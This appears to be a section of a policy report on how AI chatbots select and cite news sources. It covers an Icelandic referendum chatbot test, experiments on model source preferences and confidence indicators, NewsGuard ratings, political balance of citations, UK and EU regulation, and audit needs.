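Evrópuvefurinn, the Icelandic referendum service, belongs to the University of Iceland and receives state funding but makes its own editorial decisions. Before it opened to the public, Einarsson and colleagues compared two versions of it. One could use only the service's archive of about 670 relevant articles, which experts wrote between 2011 and 2013. The other searched the open web.

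Both versions used Google's Gemini models and answered the same 287 questions, which a language model had written to cover the debate. Between May and early July 2026, the five student reviewers checked 449 of the 574 answers. They judged each answer on seven criteria, including factual accuracy, and marked any source they considered unsuitable.

| | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 262 | 187 |
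| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one source marked unfit | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52% | 67% |
| Publishable, among those that answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The archive's coverage was weak because nobody had updated it since 2013. When the archive lacked the material, the chatbot usually told the user so instead of guessing. That is better than a confident error, but a voter left without an answer may turn to an ordinary chatbot.

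The open web almost always had something relevant, but the reviewers marked 87 sources as untrustworthy and 23 as irrelevant, together about 10% of the 1,088 citations they saw. Their most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or was a secondary report when the original was available.

The 6% and 35% aren't comparable, because the only problem reviewers could mark in an archive article was that it was outdated. Reviewers also knew which version they were checking, and two reviewers independently marked a source in only six answers. So the 35% is best read as how often one informed reader objected to a source.

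Checking the text alone would have missed much of the problem, because answers with a marked source were about as likely as others to answer the question (90% compared with 93%), and any difference in invented facts could have been due to chance. However, the reviewers considered fewer of them publishable (47% compared with 81%).

A service could answer from its archive when the archive covers the question and search the web when it doesn't. Einarsson and colleagues suggest something similar but didn't test it. Experts would still have to keep the archive up to date, which is feasible for one referendum but much harder for a chatbot that answers questions on any topic.

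NewsGuard (2026) is trying this on a larger scale. In June it launched a chatbot that draws its news from 12,000 publishers vetted by NewsGuard's journalists, and pays those it cites. CNN (2026) reports that the chatbot also uses thousands of other vetted sources, such as government websites, but doesn't read paywalled articles. If the vetting worked, a list like this would keep out sites like the Kalamazoo Beacon, but it would also keep out an honest new local newspaper until someone approved it. Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is especially awkward for a public body.

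A simpler option is to name trusted sites in the model's instructions and ask it to prefer them, but this is much less effective than restricting the search. In Iceland it raised the share of citations going to the listed sites from 12% to 21%. The web version that the reviewers checked already had this list and an instruction to avoid blogs and partisan sites.

### Changing how the model chooses

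When a listing gives no price, a model may assume that a shop it prefers is cheap. Song and colleagues tested ways to correct this by having five models choose between two products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop. A model with no preference would choose each shop half the time. The table shows how often the models chose the preferred shop.

| Model | No change | Same price added to both | Told the website has no relation to price | Told the avoided shop is usually cheap |
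|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Telling the models to disregard the website had almost no effect. Telling them that the avoided shop was cheap reduced the preference, but only by replacing one assumption with another that might be false. The company would also need to know which shop each model avoids. For news, the equivalent would be telling a model that a conservative outlet is usually accurate. If the outlet weren't accurate, the model would cite worse reports.

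Supplying the missing fact is safer because the model then has something better than reputation to rely on. For news, a chatbot could get missing facts by reading whole articles instead of extracts. This would take more computing and, for paywalled articles, the publisher's permission. Song and colleagues didn't test news, so it's unclear whether reading whole articles would change which outlets a chatbot cites.

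Retraining can remove a preference more completely. When the products were equally good, three smaller models initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time. Song and colleagues trained them on 5,000 pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, and Amazon's share of choices fell to between 50% and 52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, its share fell to between 18% and 25%, so unbalanced examples can create the opposite preference.

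To use this method for news, the company would need people to judge which of two articles was better. If those people lean left or right, the model may learn their preference.

Hiding a source's name also weakens a model's preference, but the web address must be hidden too. In nine of 11 models, restoring the address alone brought back more than 80% of the effect. A news chatbot that can't see names or addresses would lose an important clue to whether it is reading Reuters or a campaign site, so this method suits experiments better than a public product.

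### Showing confidence ratings

A company can also leave the sources unchanged and show readers how confident the chatbot is. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such indicators on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the experiment took place in June 2025.

Each participant saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions:

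- the answer alone
- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same rating in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence suggesting high or low confidence

The choice of indicator made little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated accuracy at 3.79 on average with source icons and 3.66 with a percentage, and the ratings did not differ significantly between any two versions. Participants reported slightly more trust with the simple label or the source icons than with the percentage. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the indicators no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

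A good indicator should help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Among participants who saw a confidence rating, a high rating raised perceived accuracy by about 0.15 points, roughly as much as the answer being right did. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers. The researchers assigned the ratings without regard to correctness, so the experiment can't show how much accurate ratings would help. It does suggest that a high confidence rating would make a chatbot's wrong answers slightly more believable.

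Readers may also misunderstand confidence percentages. In interviews with eight AI users, some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, a belief that could discourage users from checking the answer themselves.

The interviewees liked designs that showed an extract from the source, because they could see which words supported the claim. Extracts might help with the unsupported claims described earlier, since a reader could compare the claim with the extract without opening a page. The experiment didn't test extracts or include political questions, and participants saw screenshots, so they couldn't open the sources.

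### Putting a reliability score beside each source

NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its reliability ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". The ratings appear only for people who install NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month after a free two-week trial. In the company's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, and the extension shows a score of 15 out of 100 beside the link.

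If a source is labeled rather than removed, a reader who wants to know what the Russian government says can still open the TASS article, with a warning about who published it. Labels could also provide the disclosure missing from nearly all the answers with partisan lookalike sites in NewsGuard's election audit.

But people who pay for such a tool are probably already more careful than most. The extension covers more than 13,000 sites, while the chatbots in Yang's data cited 83,533, so fewer than one in six of the cited sites could have a score, although the rated sites probably receive a larger share of the links. A lookalike site only a few weeks old may have no rating when voters see it.

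A reliability score, like a political leaning score, rates the outlet, not the linked page, so readers still have to check whether the page supports the answer. NewsGuard's announcement gives no evidence that the labels help people judge claims correctly, and the small effects in Warren and colleagues' experiment are a reason not to assume that they do.

### Balancing citations politically

A company could instead require a chatbot to cite left- and right-leaning outlets in set proportions. It would first have to choose one of the baselines described earlier. The national population makes sense as a baseline for a public service that wants to reflect the whole country, as in Iceland.

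Political balance can conflict with reliability. In the earlier voter ID example, the chatbot's citations split 40/52/8 between left, centre and right. Only 5 of the 36 right-leaning outlets had passed the first reliability rating, compared with 20 left-leaning outlets. If all the current citations go to approved outlets, the company can equalise left and right in at least three ways.

| Method | Left / centre / right | Result |
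|---|---|---|
| Cite the 5 approved right-leaning outlets more | 30 / 40 / 30 | Each receives 6 citations on average, against 1.5 for each approved left-leaning outlet |
| Spread the right-leaning citations over all 36 outlets | 30 / 40 / 30 | About 26 citations go to outlets that failed the rating |
| Replace left-leaning citations with centrist ones | 8 / 84 / 8 | All sources remain approved, but readers see little from either side |

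If the second rating in that example is right and 15 right-leaning outlets are reliable, the first method gives each of them only two citations, and most of the conflict between reliability and balance disappears. The company should therefore check whether its ratings are fair before it cites less reliable sources for the sake of balance.

The case for balancing cited sources is strongest on questions of value, where readers should be able to read each position in the words of people who hold it. Sources with different loyalties can also expose errors that like-minded outlets miss.

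On factual questions, a quota can mislead readers. If good studies agree that a law had no detectable effect on turnout in one state, adding a weak study to balance the list would misrepresent the evidence. A quota would also depend on leaning scores that many sites lack and that can't describe individual articles. It would also reward anyone who set up a site on whichever side had too few sources, including the operators of lookalike sites.

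Even if a chatbot cites one outlet from each side, its answer may describe only one side's argument. Einarsson and colleagues propose judging the balance of the whole answer separately from its sources, because an answer can be one-sided even when every source is acceptable.

Reliability and balance won't always conflict. In the Icelandic test of the trusted-site list, the audiences of the cited news outlets matched the population with or without the list. But the list had only a weak effect on citations, so the test provides little evidence about a strict filter. For most questions, a better rule than a quota would be to choose factual sources for reliability and, where values are in dispute, to cite a clearly identified supporter for each main position. Neither Einarsson and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested such a rule.

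### Binding rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set special rules for Google because it decided in October 2025 that the company has "strategic market status" in general search. These rules don't apply to ChatGPT or Perplexity.

The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it or has another commercial agreement with it, so it can't favour licensing partners in the ranking. The CMA imposed the requirement on 17 June and gave Google until 17 December to comply. It declined to define "objective", and the requirement doesn't mention political balance. A ranking based on reliability could presumably comply even if the cited outlets leaned left.

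Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and must give users a clear way to reach the source. Most of the requirement was due to take effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it.

The CMA dropped two ideas that would have mattered to people who study citations. The first was a reference in its draft guidance to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that these would be hard to identify and that it might have to list dozens of irrelevant pages, and the CMA agreed that the term was ambiguous and technically difficult. The second was a reference to publishing measures of factual accuracy, dropped partly because readers couldn't compare Google's figures with those of rivals that published none. Google must still explain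 how it measures accuracy.

The same requirement lets publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without losing their place in ordinary results. Google will offer these controls worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). This gives publishers bargaining power, but readers could lose good sources. The BBC was already missing from Gemini's answers in IPPR's test. If it now withdraws from AI Overviews, Google will have to get British news from other sources.

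The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) criticised the drafts for not addressing the causes of Google's market power. A further requirement, on user choice, was still undecided in late October, according to the CMA's *Google’s general search services* (2026).

Articles 34 and 35 of the European Union's Digital Services Act require the largest search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to public debate and elections. The European Commission has designated Google Search and Bing as search engines of this size. The Act doesn't prescribe how search engines should choose or display sources in AI answers, and it sets no quota for political balance.

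### What outside auditors would need

The links in an answer and a company's description of its policies can't show at which step an outlet was left out. Auditors would need records from each step to find the cause.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the company would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Did the search find the outlet? | The rewritten queries and all the pages found, in order |
| Did the model pass over it? | The text that the model received and the pages it cited |
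| Did the outlet's name affect the choice? | A way to rerun the model on the same pages with names and addresses hidden |
| Did a licensing deal or product update matter? | Dates of deals, changes in crawler access and new versions |
| Did readers see and open the source? | The position of each link and the number of clicks |

The British rules give outsiders little of this. The CMA first proposed an independent audit but settled for an implementation plan from Google and regular compliance reports. The detailed figures go to the CMA, which expects Google to publish only a summary or a version without confidential material. Publishers will receive figures on how users engage with their own pages, but these won't show which competing pages Google found and left out.

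The CMA may judge the attribution rule partly by the number of links in AI answers and by users' trust. Both are poor measures of citation accuracy, because a chatbot can add links that don't support its claims, and links can raise trust even when few people open them.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest search engines, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request data to study the risks that the Act covers. To get data on citation bias, researchers would have to link it to one of those risks, such as harm to elections.

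Users' questions can reveal their health or politics, so companies have good reason not to release them freely. Auditors could avoid most of this problem by submitting their own questions and receiving full records only for those. They would still need a summary of what people usually ask, so that their test questions resembled real ones.

Even with complete records, someone has to judge the sources. The Icelandic reviewers earned about €10.45 per answer, so checking 1,000 answers at that rate would cost roughly €10,000. Einarsson and colleagues suggest having a second language model check each cited page against written criteria before the reader sees the answer. This would add to the cost of answering each question, and people would first have to test the model against human judgements, including for political bias.
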